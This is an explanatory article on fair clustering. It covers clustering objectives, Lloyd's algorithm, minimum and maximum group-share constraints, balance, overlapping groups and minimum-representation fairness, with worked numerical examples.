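# Minimum-representation constraints in clustering: what alpha-representation requires and how fair assignment enforces it

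## Clustering, its cost, and why group shares became a concern

Clustering divides data records into clusters, sets whose members resemble one another, without anyone specifying beforehand what the clusters should be. Companies use it to segment customers, streaming services to sort songs and programmes, and medical researchers to find subgroups of patients in a study. When the records describe people, the clusters can differ sharply in make-up, and one may contain almost no women or hardly anyone from an ethnic minority. A minimum-representation constraint prevents this by requiring a demographic group to make up at least some fraction alpha of a cluster's members. A group that reaches this fraction is alpha-represented in the cluster. The constraint is hard to add to an ordinary clustering method because it interferes with the method's simplest step, assigning each record to the closest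 cluster.

### Points, centres and three costs

Each record is a point, a list of numbers such as age, income and weekly working hours, and the distance between two points stands for how unlike the two records are. The analyst fixes k, the number of clusters. A solution then has two parts: a set S of at most k centres, the locations that stand for the clusters, and an assignment φ that sends every point j to one centre φ(j). All the points with the same centre form a cluster. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Clustering*, write the three standard problems as follows, with d for distance:

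$$k\text{-center:}\quad \min_{S,\varphi}\ \max_{j}\ d(j,\varphi(j))$$

$$k\text{-median:}\quad \min_{S,\varphi}\ \sum_{j} d(j,\varphi(j))$$

$$k\text{-means:}\quad \min_{S,\varphi}\ \sum_{j} d(j,\varphi(j))^2$$

The k-center, k-median and k-means objectives differ in how much weight they give a point far from its centre. Suppose ten points sit at distance 1 from their centre and an eleventh sits at distance 10. The k-center cost is 10, and the ten close points have no effect on it. The k-median cost is 20, half of it from the distant point. The k-means cost is 110, with 100 from the distant point. A k-means centre may lie anywhere in space, while a k-median centre usually has to be one of the points. "Clustering cost" on its own normally means one of the two sums, k-median or k-means.

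The meaning of the clustering cost depends on the application. In operations research, the study of how to run services and logistics, the points may be residents and the centres schools or fire stations, so a lower cost means less travel. In machine learning, distance measures dissimilarity, and as Dickerson and colleagues point out, the cost is only a proxy for the analyst's goal of finding the structure in the data. A constraint that raises the cost by a tenth therefore adds travel in the first setting, while in the second it worsens a proxy for that goal.

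### Lloyd's algorithm and where it gets stuck

The standard method for k-means dates from 1957 and bears the name of Stuart Lloyd. It runs as follows.

1. Pick k starting centres, for example k random points.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the points in its cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Neither step can raise the cost, because the nearest centre adds the least cost for each point when the centres are fixed, and the mean has the smallest total squared distance to a cluster's points when the clusters are fixed. There are only finitely many ways to divide n points into k clusters, so the cost cannot keep dropping forever and the algorithm stops. The same alternation works for k-median, except that step 3 picks the cluster member with the smallest total distance to the others.

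The algorithm stops at a local optimum, where changing only the assignment or only the centres brings no improvement, though changing both at once may give a better clustering. For example, suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle 1 unit tall and 4 units wide, with k = 2 and the two left-hand corners as starting centres. The top two points go to the top centre and the bottom two to the bottom centre. The centres then move to the midpoints of the long sides and stay there. Every point is 2 units from its centre, so the total squared distance is 16. Pairing the points left and right instead would reduce the total to 1. Choosing two corners at random as starting centres leads to the worse clustering one time in three, and widening the rectangle can make the gap between the two totals arbitrarily large.

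Real data can produce the same failure. Conrads, Drexler and colleagues (2024), in *Local Search k-means++ with Foresight*, compressed an image to four colours by clustering its pixels. Lloyd's algorithm stopped at a solution with a cost of 55.18 × 10⁸, although one with a cost of 43.09 × 10⁸ existed, and the higher-cost solution gave a visibly worse image. The usual remedy, k-means++, spreads out the starting centres by choosing each new one at random, with probability proportional to a point's squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. This helps a great deal, but not always. In another of their examples, with nine natural clusters, k-means++ put two starting centres in one cluster and none in another, and Lloyd's algorithm could not correct this.

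K-means is NP-hard, so finding an optimal clustering is generally impractical. A fast algorithm for k-means, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, though this question, known as P versus NP, remains open. Conrads and colleagues note that k-means is NP-hard even for k = 2.

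Researchers therefore look for rho-approximations, which are algorithms whose result costs at most rho times the optimum on every input. For k-center, a fast 2-approximation exists, and Bercea, Groß and colleagues (2018) note in *On the cost of essentially fair clusterings* that no fast algorithm can achieve a smaller factor unless P equals NP. Lloyd's algorithm with arbitrary starting centres has no such guarantee for any rho, as the stretched rectangle shows. k-means++ chooses better starting centres, which guarantees that its average cost is within a factor of the optimum that grows with the logarithm of k.

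### When the points are people

A sensitive feature is an attribute such as gender or race, and a group is the set of points that share one value of it. Lawless and Günlük (2024), in *Fair Minimum Representation Clustering via Integer Programming*, allow each point to have several sensitive features. Groups of the same feature never overlap, but groups of different features do, so the same person can be counted both as a woman and as a member of a racial group. The sensitive feature is normally a label that is not used to compute distances.

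Group shares matter when someone makes decisions based on the clusters. *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* (Cheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender that clusters its loan applicants. A clustering with a low clustering cost may still systematically place members of a minority in the high-risk cluster. Bercea and colleagues consider a city that must assign children to schools. Minimizing the longest journey is a k-center problem with limits on school size, and its solution may leave some schools with too many boys and others with too many girls. Lawless and Günlük consider an organisation that clusters its voters into constituencies, each of which elects a committee member, and a broadcaster or music service that sorts its material into channels or playlists.

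Group shares do not matter in the same way in all these cases. In the lending example, being placed in the high-risk cluster is itself the harm. In the committee example, a group gains from having a large share of a constituency, but not from having a small share of every constituency.

Deleting the sensitive feature does little to balance the groups in each cluster, since clustering usually leaves that feature out of the coordinates already. The imbalance comes from the remaining features, which may correlate with the sensitive one. Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann (2026), in *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, give income and height as examples. If men are on average taller, clusters that separate tall people from short people will also partly separate men from women.

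As evidence, Mantuano and colleagues cite an experiment on college admissions. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues trained a model to rank applicants to a selective American university, then removed the data on race and ethnicity. The share of under-represented minorities in the top fifth of the ranking fell from 53% to 20%, while the average test-score percentile there rose only from 97.0 to 97.8. The experiment involved ranking, not clustering, and the model had learned from past decisions in which the college could consider race. Even the 20% was above the minority share of all applicants, which was 16%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that dropping a feature can greatly change a group's outcome with little gain in test scores, but weaker evidence that the remaining features disadvantage the group.

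More practically, deleting the tag prevents anyone from counting how many members of a group a cluster contains, so nobody can notice or correct a skewed cluster.

Most work on algorithmic fairness concerns classification, where the algorithm predicts something that later turns out true or false. A bank that predicts defaults eventually learns who repaid. It can then compute how often it wrongly flagged good borrowers in each group, and a fairness criterion can require those error rates to match. In clustering, no later event reveals that a customer belonged in cluster 3. Dickerson and colleagues quote the computer scientist Shai Ben-David as saying that clustering "does not have a well defined ground truth". Fair clustering therefore needs criteria that don't rely on error rates. Some researchers compare how far the members of each group lie, on average, from their centres. Others look at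 who is in each cluster, and minimum-representation constraints belong to this larger line of work.

### The 2017 paper and the far-away centre

That line began with the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which is based on outcomes and needs no proof of intent. The doctrine grew from a 1971 US Supreme Court ruling on the Duke Power Company, which had required a high-school diploma and a general intelligence test for certain jobs. The requirements kept out Black applicants, and neither had been shown to relate to job performance. The Court held that the law forbids open discrimination and also practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" (*Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, Teaching American History). *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman et al., 2014) turned the doctrine into a numerical test for algorithms. The test generalises a rule of thumb from US employment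 regulators, who treat a group's selection rate as suspect when it falls below 80% of another group's.

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues extended the idea to clustering in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (2018, first presented at NIPS 2017). If each cluster may later lead to a different decision, having every group present in every cluster in roughly equal measure stops those decisions from falling mainly on one group. They worked with two groups, red and blue, and scored a cluster by its balance, the ratio of the smaller group to the larger, which is 1 for equal numbers and 0 when one group is missing.

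They also measured the balance of ordinary clusterings. They used hospital records of diabetes patients, calls from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign and entries from the 1994 US census, with between 600 and 1,000 records from each. They computed distances from numerical features such as age and time in hospital, and used gender (for the bank, marital status) as the sensitive feature. They ran standard k-center and k-median algorithms on each dataset, and in four of the six combinations balance fell to 0 for larger k. On the bank data, k-median produced three single-group clusters once k reached 12. This is partly because more clusters means smaller ones, and a cluster with one member can contain only one group. Still, the experiment is more direct evidence about clustering than the admissions study, since the algorithms separated people by gender or marital status without using either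 as an input.

Under a fairness rule, the best solution may assign a point to a centre that is not its nearest, and this geometric observation shaped the later algorithms. Chierichetti and colleagues illustrate it with a drawing of six points. A numerical version has red points at 0, 2 and 10 on a line and blue points at 1, 8 and 11. For k = 2, the lowest-cost k-median clustering is {0, 1, 2} and {8, 10, 11}, with centres at 1 and 10 and a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. The first cluster has two reds and one blue, and the second has two blues and one red.

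If each cluster must contain equal numbers of red and blue points, the lowest-cost solution becomes {0, 1, 2, 8} and {10, 11}, at a cost of 9 + 1 = 10. The centres are still at 1 and 10, but the blue point at 8 is assigned to the centre 7 units away instead of the one 2 units away.

In standard k-means, each cluster consists of the points closest to its centre, which Cheng and colleagues call the locality property. The centres therefore determine the clusters, and finding a good clustering amounts to finding good centres. Under constraints on group shares, the centres no longer determine the clusters. The second step of Lloyd's algorithm, which assigns points to centres and is otherwise trivial, becomes an optimisation problem of its own.

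### Writing the assignment as an optimisation problem

That problem is usually written as an integer program, which minimises a linear cost subject to linear equations and inequalities, with variables that must be whole numbers. Each pair of a point and a centre has a variable that equals 1 if the point goes to that centre and 0 otherwise. Each point's variables must add up to 1, and the cost is the sum of each variable times the corresponding distance (squared for k-means). A rule about shares can also be written as a linear inequality. For example, "at least 30% women" means that the number of women in the cluster, minus 0.3 times the number of members, must not be negative. Integer programs are NP-hard in general, although commercial solvers handle many large ones in practice.

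A linear program drops the whole-number requirement, and polynomial-time algorithms solve it exactly. In this relaxation, a variable can take a value such as 0.4, so that two fifths of a pupil attend one school and three fifths another. The resulting fractional assignment never has a higher cost than the best whole assignment, which makes it a useful benchmark, but it must still be converted into one where each pupil attends a single school.

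Some assignment problems avoid this difficulty because they are minimum-cost flow problems, which send a given amount of flow through a network from a source to a sink at the lowest total cost. Each link has a capacity and a cost per unit of flow. When the capacities and the amount of flow are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow also consists of whole numbers, and fast algorithms can find it. Assigning pupils to schools with a fixed number of places is one such problem. Each pupil is one unit of flow, and the capacity of each school's link to the sink is its number of places. A minimum share cannot be expressed as directly in this form, because the number of women a cluster needs depends on how many other people are assigned to it.

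## What it takes for a group to be represented in every cluster

Write X_g for the set of points that belong to group g, and |·| for the number of points in a set. Group g is alpha-represented in a cluster C when

$$|C \cap X_g| \;\ge\; \alpha_g\,|C|$$

Lawless and Günlük, who proposed this definition, mostly use one threshold for all groups, but alpha_g may differ from group to group. Suppose a cluster has 40 members, 9 of them women, and the minimum share for women is 25%. The cluster needs 10 women, so it is one short. Adding one woman is not enough, because a cluster of 41 needs 10.25 women. Adding two women is enough (11 of 42), and so is removing four men (9 of 36), but removing three men is not.

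These sums are easier if the inequality is rearranged so that each member of the group scores 1 − alpha_g and everyone else scores −alpha_g. The group is then alpha-represented exactly when the cluster's total score is zero or more. In the example, each woman scores 0.75 and each man −0.25, so the total is 6.75 − 7.75 = −1. Adding a woman raises the total by 0.75 and removing a man raises it by 0.25, which is why the repair takes two more women or four fewer men. Cheng and colleagues use a more general form that includes share rules as a special case. Every point has a coefficient, and the coefficients in each cluster must sum to zero or more.

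A single cluster can represent several groups at once. Lawless and Günlük note that at most ⌊1/alpha⌋ groups of one sensitive feature can reach a common threshold alpha in the same cluster (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down). This allows up to four groups at a threshold of 25% and up to two at 50%. If two groups reach the 50% threshold, each must have exactly half the members.

### The same minimum in every cluster

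The stricter requirement is that each group reaches its minimum share in all non-empty clusters. Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, call this minority protection. Adding up the inequality over all clusters shows how high the minimum can be. Every point is in exactly one cluster, so for n points

$$|X_g| = \sum_C |C \cap X_g| \;\ge\; \alpha_g \sum_C |C| = \alpha_g\, n$$

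and therefore alpha_g ≤ |X_g|/n, the group's share of the whole data. Put differently, the overall share is the average of the shares in the clusters, weighted by cluster size, and the lowest value can't exceed the average. No clustering can guarantee a group of 8% more than 8% everywhere.

If the minimum equals the group's overall share of 8%, every cluster must contain exactly 8%, since any cluster above that would need another one below it. A lower minimum lets the shares vary. For example, suppose 80 of 1,000 people belong to the group and there are ten clusters of 100. A minimum of 6% requires 6 members of the group in each cluster, or 60 in total, and the other 20 can go anywhere. One cluster could have 26 members of the group while the other nine have 6 each.

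The condition alpha_g ≤ |X_g|/n is also sufficient if k is only an upper limit on the number of clusters, as it is for Bera and colleagues and for Cheng and colleagues. A single cluster containing every point has the overall group shares, so it meets every minimum that satisfies the condition. It may be a poor clustering, but it shows that a solution exists. If points can be split between centres, a solution with exactly k clusters exists for every k, because assigning an equal fraction of each point to each centre gives every cluster the overall shares.

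### Merging two clusters

If two clusters both meet the minimum shares, so does the cluster formed by merging them. Suppose one has 3 women among 10 members (30%) and the other has 8 among 40 (20%). Together they have 11 among 50, or 22%. The merged share always lies between the two original shares because it is their weighted average. The result also follows from the scores, because the merged cluster's score is the sum of two scores that are each at least zero. The same holds for maximum shares.

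*Approximating Fair k-Min-Sum-Radii in Euclidean Space* (Drexler, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) calls constraints of this kind mergeable. It contrasts a minimum cluster size, which is mergeable, with a maximum size, which is not. For example, two schools of 300 pupils each are within a limit of 400, but merging them would exceed it.

The merging property means that reducing the number of clusters never makes the constraint unattainable. If a clustering with seven clusters meets the minimum shares, merging any two of them gives a clustering with six that also meets them. The property also simplifies hierarchical clustering, which produces a tree of clusters nested inside larger clusters. *Fair Hierarchical Clustering* (2020), which calls the property "union-closed", points out that only the lowest level above the single points needs checking, because every larger cluster is a union of clusters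 that already meet the constraint. Bera and colleagues also use the property in their proof that repairing the assignment for fixed centres increases the clustering objective only slightly.

Splitting a cluster that meets the minimum can produce one that does not. A cluster of 40 people with 10 women meets a 25% minimum, but if it splits into two halves with 9 women and 1 woman, the second half is 5% women.

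### Exactly k clusters of whole people

An empty cluster satisfies the constraint for every group, because 0 ≥ alpha_g · 0. This is harmless when k is an upper limit, but not when an analyst needs exactly k clusters, such as ten constituencies. Lawless and Günlük therefore require at least one point in each cluster, as do Mantuano and colleagues, and Chierichetti and colleagues define the problem with exactly k clusters from the start. This rule excludes the solution that puts everybody into one cluster, so comparing alpha_g with the group's overall share is no longer enough to tell whether a solution exists.

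If alpha_g is above zero, however small, each non-empty cluster needs at least one member of group g, so k can't exceed the number of people in the group. Mantuano and colleagues give the example of 21 points in three groups of seven, which can't be divided into eight clusters that each contain all three groups. *Fair Correlation Clustering in Forests* (2023) studies how to group the vertices of a graph so that linked vertices mostly end up together. Some of its instances have only two vertices of each colour, so any solution has one or two clusters, even under a relaxed fairness rule, but finding an optimal solution is still NP-hard.

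Rounding can make a minimum impossible to meet even when the group has enough members to put one in each cluster. Suppose 8 of 100 people belong to the group, the minimum is 8%, and k = 5. A cluster with one member of the group can hold at most 12 people, since 1/0.08 is 12.5, and a cluster with two can hold 25. The best way to spread the eight is 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which makes room for 25 + 25 + 25 + 12 + 12 = 99 people, one too few. Four clusters of 25 work, and so do five clusters if the minimum drops to 7.5%, because the limits then rise to 13 and 26 and there is room for 104.

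Rounding problems of this kind matter less as clusters grow. Spreading each group as evenly as possible over k clusters keeps its count in every cluster within one person of the ideal, and one person hardly changes a group's share of a cluster of a thousand.

### Maximum shares and exact proportions

The groups of one sensitive feature share out the whole cluster between them, so a minimum for some groups is also a maximum for the rest:

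$$\frac{|C \cap X_g|}{|C|} \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{h \ne g} \alpha_h$$

where h runs over the other groups of the same feature. With two groups, a minimum of 40% for women and a maximum of 60% for men are the same rule. With more groups, the implied maximum can be very loose for a small one.

Bera and colleagues therefore set two separate bounds for each group, a minimum alpha_g and a maximum u_g. (Their paper uses β for the minimum and α for the maximum, as do Cheng and colleagues. Makarychev's 2023 lecture slides, *Fair Representation Clustering*, use α for the minimum and β for the maximum.) In their experiments, the minimum is 80% of the group's overall share and the maximum is the overall share divided by 0.8. For three groups that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, the bounds are as follows:

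| Group | Share of the data | Minimum share | Maximum implied by the other minimums | Maximum under Bera and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 60% | 48% | 68% | 75% |
| Middle | 30% | 24% | 44% | 37.5% |
| Smallest | 10% | 8% | 28% | 12.5% |

The explicit maximum has no effect on the largest group, because the minimums for the other two already limit it to 68% of a cluster. It matters a lot for the smallest group, which under the minimums alone could make up 28% of a cluster, nearly three times its overall share. Because the middle and smallest groups can't exceed 37.5% and 12.5%, the largest must also have at least 50%, slightly more than its stated minimum.

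*Clustering without Over-Representation* (Ahmadian, Epasto and colleagues, 2019) caps each group's share of a cluster at u but sets no minimum. Its motivating example is online advertising, where a company sorts its keyword auctions into clusters and then tunes the auction settings for each. An advertiser with a large market share in a cluster could manipulate those settings, so the cap limits each advertiser's share. The averaging argument applies in reverse, so u can't be below the overall share of the largest group. Every cluster must also have at least ⌈1/u⌉ points (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), because in a smaller cluster a single point would exceed the cap.

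Under a cap, each cluster must contain more than one group, but no particular group is guaranteed a place. With five news outlets and a cap of one half, a cluster of articles may come entirely from two outlets. This is fine for Ahmadian and colleagues' purposes, but it does not protect a small demographic group unless there are only two groups, because then a cap on one sets a minimum for the other.

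The strictest rule sets the minimum and the maximum both equal to the overall share. Carta, Drexler and colleagues (2024), in *FPT Approximations for Fair k-Min-Sum-Radii*, call it exact fairness:

$$\frac{|C \cap X_g|}{|C|} = \frac{|X_g|}{n} \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ and cluster } C$$

The maximums are redundant here because minimums equal to the overall shares already force every cluster to match those shares. When all groups have the same size, the rule requires every cluster to contain equal numbers from each group. *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (2025) still uses exact proportions. It studies how to find the exactly proportional clustering closest to an existing one, where the distance between two clusterings is the number of pairs of points that are together in one and apart in the other.

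Exact proportions are brittle when people can't be split between clusters. Bercea and colleagues observe that if the data have two red points for every three blue ones, every cluster must consist of indivisible blocks of two red and three blue. A dataset of 60 women and 40 men contains 20 blocks of three women and two men, so it allows up to 20 clusters. Adding one woman makes the numbers 61 and 40, which have no common factor greater than 1, so the smallest block is the whole dataset and the only solution is a single cluster. Ahmadian and colleagues make this objection to exact proportions, and it is a strong one, because a fairness rule's effect shouldn't depend on whether the data include one more person.

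### Balance

Chierichetti and colleagues' original measure, balance, is a ratio between groups, while alpha is a share of the cluster. For m groups, the balance of a cluster is the smallest ratio between the sizes of any two groups in it,

$$\text{balance}(C) = \min_{g \ne h} \frac{|C \cap X_g|}{|C \cap X_h|}$$

and the balance of a clustering is the lowest balance among its clusters.

For two groups the conversion is exact. If the smaller group has a share p of the cluster, the larger has 1 − p, and the balance is p/(1 − p). This is at least t exactly when

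$$p \;\ge\; \frac{t}{1+t}$$

A balance of at least t is equivalent to each of the two groups making up at least t/(1+t) of the cluster. A balance of 1 means half each, 0.8 means at least 44.4% each, and 0.5 means at least a third each.

For m groups there are only one-way implications. Suppose the balance is at least t and the smallest group has a share s. Every other group then has at most s/t, and since all the shares add up to 1, s + (m−1)s/t ≥ 1. This gives

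$$s \;\ge\; \frac{t}{t+m-1}$$

In the other direction, if every group has at least a share alpha, the largest has at most 1 − (m−1)alpha, so

$$\text{balance}(C) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-(m-1)\alpha}$$

Converting a balance requirement into a minimum share and back weakens it. With four groups, a balance of 0.5 guarantees each group at least 1/7 of the cluster, and a cluster with 1, 2, 2 and 2 members from the four groups meets both limits exactly. But a minimum share of 1/7 only guarantees a balance of 1/4, as a cluster with 1, 1, 1 and 4 members shows. Replacing either rule with the other therefore makes the requirement stricter or looser for some clusters.

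The difference matters more when the groups have unequal sizes. By the same summing argument as before, no clustering can have a higher balance than the data as a whole. Mantuano and colleagues describe the highest level of fairness as each group having the same representation in every cluster as in the dataset. With two groups, reaching the balance of the data guarantees this, but with three it need not, because balance compares only the smallest and largest groups in a cluster and lets the size of the middle one vary fairly freely. For example, groups of 60, 30 and 10 people have a balance of 10/60, or 1/6. If one cluster contains 30, 25 and 5 of them and the other contains 30, 5 and 5, both clusters have a balance of 1/6, the highest possible, yet the middle group makes up 42% of the first and 12.5% of the second.

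Whole people affect balance as well. Since the balance of the data may be out of reach for a given k, Mantuano and colleagues replace it in their experiments by

$$\frac{\lfloor \text{size of the smallest group} / k \rfloor}{\lceil \text{size of the largest group} / k \rceil}$$

Spreading every group evenly always achieves this value, because each cluster then has at least as many members of each group as the numerator and at most as many as the denominator. On large datasets the correction is tiny. For 12,790 single and 27,214 married bank customers and k = 15, it lowers the balance from 0.4700 to 0.4694. On small datasets it can be larger than necessary. For three groups of seven and k = 3, it gives 2/3, although placing 2, 2 and 3 members of each group in the three clusters achieves a perfect balance of 1. For the same groups and k = 8, it gives 0, which imposes no constraint.

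Bera and colleagues define "balance" differently from Chierichetti and colleagues, so values under the two definitions are not comparable. Bera and colleagues divide a group's share of a cluster by its share of the data, or the reverse, and take the smaller ratio. A cluster that draws 8% of its points from a group that makes up 10% of the data scores 0.8 by their measure.

### People who belong to several groups

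A person has a gender, a race and an age, so they can belong to several groups at once. Chierichetti and colleagues' two groups can't overlap, but Bera and colleagues made overlap one of their main extensions, giving the example of an African-American senior woman. In their model, each group has its own pair of bounds, even if it shares members with other groups. They write Δ for the largest number of groups that any one person belongs to, so constraints on sex and race together give Δ = 2.

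The limit alpha_g ≤ |X_g|/n, the single cluster that meets all the bounds, and the merging property each concern one group at a time, so they still hold when groups overlap. The implied maximums need more care, because only groups defined by the same feature add up to 100%. Minimums for women and for Black people imply no maximum for people over 60, who may be women or Black.

Constraining one feature does not reliably balance another. Bera and colleagues tested this with k-means, k = 4 and the 80% bounds, and looked at the three largest clusters. On the 1994 US census data, bounds on race also produced acceptable shares by sex, but bounds on sex left the shares by race far outside their limits. On the Portuguese bank data, bounds on marital status left a large imbalance between customers who had defaulted on credit and those who had not. These results come from a handful of datasets at one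 value of k, so they don't establish how often this happens, but they do show that an analyst who cares about two features has to constrain both.

Setting minimums for women and for Black people does not guarantee that Black women are represented. A cluster of 100 people with 40 women and 20 Black members meets minimums of 40% and 20% even if all the Black members are men. Two minimum shares force an overlap only when they add up to more than 100%, which is rare for minorities. Black women can be protected by treating them as a separate group with its own minimum. The inequality has the same form, but the new group is smaller than either of the original groups, and k, the number of clusters, can't exceed its size. Adding a group for every combination of gender, race and age band can easily produce a group of three people, which limits k to three.

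### Choosing the minimum

Bera and colleagues derive all their bounds from one number δ, with

$$\alpha_g = (1-\delta)\,\frac{|X_g|}{n}, \qquad u_g = \frac{1}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{|X_g|}{n}$$

The rule requires exact proportionality at δ = 0 and imposes no constraint at δ = 1. They usually set δ = 0.2, following the 80% rule in US employment practice. Ordinary k-means can violate these bounds substantially. For k between 2 and 10, the largest violation for any group in any cluster was 773 people on the census data (32,561 records), 192 on Taiwanese credit-card data (30,000) and 22 on the bank data (4,521).

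Mantuano and colleagues also use one number, a tolerance λ between 0 and 1, but apply it to the balance of the data instead of the group's share. Each cluster's balance must be at least (1−λ) times that of the whole dataset. With a tolerance of 0.2, a group that makes up 8% of the data must make up at least 6.4% of each cluster under δ and 6.5% under λ. The difference is larger for two groups of equal size, where the minimums are 40% and 44.4%.

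The tolerance matches the 80% rule more closely than δ does, because the rule compares selection rates. If being placed in a cluster counts as being selected, a group's selection rate is the fraction of its members placed there. With two groups, the smaller group's rate divided by the larger group's equals the ratio of the two groups in the cluster divided by their ratio in the data. A tolerance of 0.2 keeps this value at 80% or more. Under δ = 0.2, it can fall to 79% when the smaller group makes up 8% of the data, and to 67% when each group makes up half.

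But the tolerance only keeps the smaller group from being too rare in a cluster, and hardly limits how concentrated it can be. Consider 1,000 loan applicants, 80 of them from a minority. The balance of the data is 80/920, or 0.087, so a tolerance of 0.2 sets the target at 0.070. Suppose the high-risk cluster has 15 people, 14 of them from the minority, and the other 985 applicants form the low-risk cluster. The balances are 1/14 and 66/919, both just above 0.07, so the clustering passes, though this is the outcome a lender should avoid. Bera and colleagues' maximum, 10% for this group, rules it out. When being in a particular cluster is itself the harm, the group needs a maximum share rather than a minimum.

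Both parameters tie the minimum to what the data contain, so some solution always exists when k is an upper limit. In other applications, the threshold is set independently of the data. In Lawless and Günlük's committee example, a group needs half a constituency to elect its candidate, and Canadian television channels must carry at least 50% Canadian programming. A group that makes up 30% of the voters can't have half of every constituency. Lawless and Günlük therefore require only some of the clusters to meet the threshold, a condition they call minimum-representation fairness, or MR-fairness.

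## Requiring representation in some clusters instead of all

In *Fair Minimum Representation Clustering*, Lawless and Günlük (2023) argue for MR-fairness with the example of a voting system that sorts voters into districts, keeping people who live close together in the same district where possible. A minority makes up 30% of the vote, and a proportional clustering gives it 30% of every district. This meets even the strictest version of the every-cluster rule, but the minority loses every seat if people vote along group lines.

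To put numbers on this, take 1,000 voters, 300 of them from the minority, and ten districts of 100. With 30 minority voters in each district, the minority wins nothing. With 51 in each of five districts, it wins five seats using 255 voters, and the remaining 45 are too few to win a sixth. In general, when all clusters have the same size n/k, a group can reach the threshold in at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{|X_g|}{\lceil \alpha_g\, n/k \rceil} \right\rfloor$$

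clusters, or in all k if this number is larger than k. For a threshold of 25% it is 300/25 = 12, so the minority can reach 25% in all ten districts. For a majority it is five. When the threshold is above the group's overall share, the group has to concentrate in some clusters and give up others.

Ordinary clustering does not produce such concentrations. Lawless and Günlük give an example from the Adult dataset, which holds 1994 census data on 48,842 people, about 15% of them non-white. They treat the clusters as districts for a local committee and ignore geography. White people dominate every cluster that Lloyd's algorithm finds, even with 20 clusters. Yet the dataset has about 7,300 non-white people, enough for a majority in five of 20 equal clusters.

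This example shows that a small group will rarely get a majority in any cluster unless the analyst asks for one. It does not show that Lloyd's algorithm sorts people by race, because a clustering that ignored race would also have a white majority of about 85% in every cluster, and would be close to ideal by the every-cluster rule. Larger groups can miss out too. In the same researchers' tests on Taiwanese credit-card records, where 60% of customers are men and 40% women, ordinary k-means gave one sex a majority in as many as 11 more clusters than the other, with k no higher than 14.

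### Counting the clusters that represent a group

MR-fairness counts clusters. Write Λ(C, X_g, alpha_g) for the number of clusters in the clustering C in which group g is alpha-represented. The clustering is MR-fair if

$$\Lambda(C, X_g, \alpha_g) \;\ge\; \beta_g \quad \text{for every group } g$$

where the analyst chooses the whole number beta_g for each group. Setting beta_g = 0 asks for nothing. Setting beta_g = k recovers the every-cluster rule, because there are only k clusters and the group must reach its minimum in all of them.

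When a group must be represented in only some clusters, the analyst fixes how many but not which ones. This choice doesn't arise when every cluster must represent the group. If a group must reach its threshold in five of ten clusters, there are 252 ways to pick the five, and which five give the lowest clustering objective depends on where the group's members lie. With several groups the choices interact, since two groups of the same feature can't both have a majority in one cluster.

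MR-fairness also lacks the merging property. Merging two clusters that both represent a group gives one cluster that represents it, so the count drops by one. Merging a cluster that represents the group with one that does not may leave no cluster that represents it. Suppose 60 men and 40 women form two clusters, one with 55 men and 5 women and the other with 5 men and 35 women, and each sex must have a majority in at least one cluster. This clustering meets the requirement, but merging the two clusters gives one that is 40% women, which does not. Asking for fewer clusters can therefore make the constraint impossible to meet, and putting everyone into a single cluster may not satisfy it. The proof by Bera and colleagues that repairing the assignment adds little to the clustering objective relies on merging, so it does not apply to MR-fairness.

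Diversity-aware clustering, an older family of rules, sets a minimum number of centres from each group. This makes sense when the centres are the outcome, as when an editor picks k photographs to summarise a collection. Lawless and Günlük argue that it does not suit voting, where a district's members elect its representative and the outcome therefore depends on who the members are.

### Two ways to set the number of clusters

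Lawless and Günlük leave beta_g to the application but study two formulas. Both start from the limit of ⌊1/alpha⌋ groups of one feature per cluster, which leaves k⌊1/alpha⌋ places to hand out across all the clusters. *Cluster statistical parity* divides the places equally among the groups:

$$\beta_g = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha} \right\rfloor k \right\rfloor$$

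where |𝒢| is the number of groups. *Cluster equality of opportunity* divides them in proportion to group size:

$$\beta_g = \left\lfloor \frac{|X_g|}{n}\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha} \right\rfloor k \right\rfloor$$

The names come from classification, where statistical parity means that a model gives every group the favourable prediction at the same rate, and equality of opportunity means that it does so among the people who merit it. The analogy is loose, because cluster statistical parity gives a group that makes up 8% of the data as many clusters as a group that makes up 92%. Equal rates per person would correspond more naturally to the proportional formula.

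Suppose two groups make up 92% and 8% of the data, with a majority threshold of alpha = 0.51 and k = 10. Each cluster can then represent at most ⌊1/0.51⌋ = 1 group. Parity sets a target of ⌊10/2⌋ = 5 clusters per group, while the proportional formula sets targets of ⌊9.2⌋ = 9 clusters for the larger group and ⌊0.8⌋ = 0 for the smaller. The smaller group's target rises to 1 only when k reaches 13, since 0.08 × 12 = 0.96 and 0.08 × 13 = 1.04.

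| k | Parity, each group | Proportional, 92% group | Proportional, 8% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| 13 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| 25 | 12 | 23 | 2 |

The proportional formula gives zero at k = 10 because it rounds down, even though the minority could have a majority in one cluster. If 1,000 people form ten clusters of 100, a majority takes 51 people and the minority has 80. The same is true for equal clusters at every k from 7 to 12: the formula gives zero, but one majority cluster is possible.

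The formulas are also very sensitive to the threshold. Lawless and Günlük describe majority voting as alpha = 0.5 but use 0.51 in their experiments. At 0.5, ⌊1/alpha⌋ is 2 instead of 1, so the number of places in both formulas doubles. Parity would require each of the two groups to make up half of every one of the ten clusters, which is possible only if the groups are equally large. The proportional formula would require the 92% group to reach its threshold in ⌊18.4⌋ = 18 of ten clusters, so it needs a cap at k whenever the threshold is low enough for two groups to share a cluster and one group is large.

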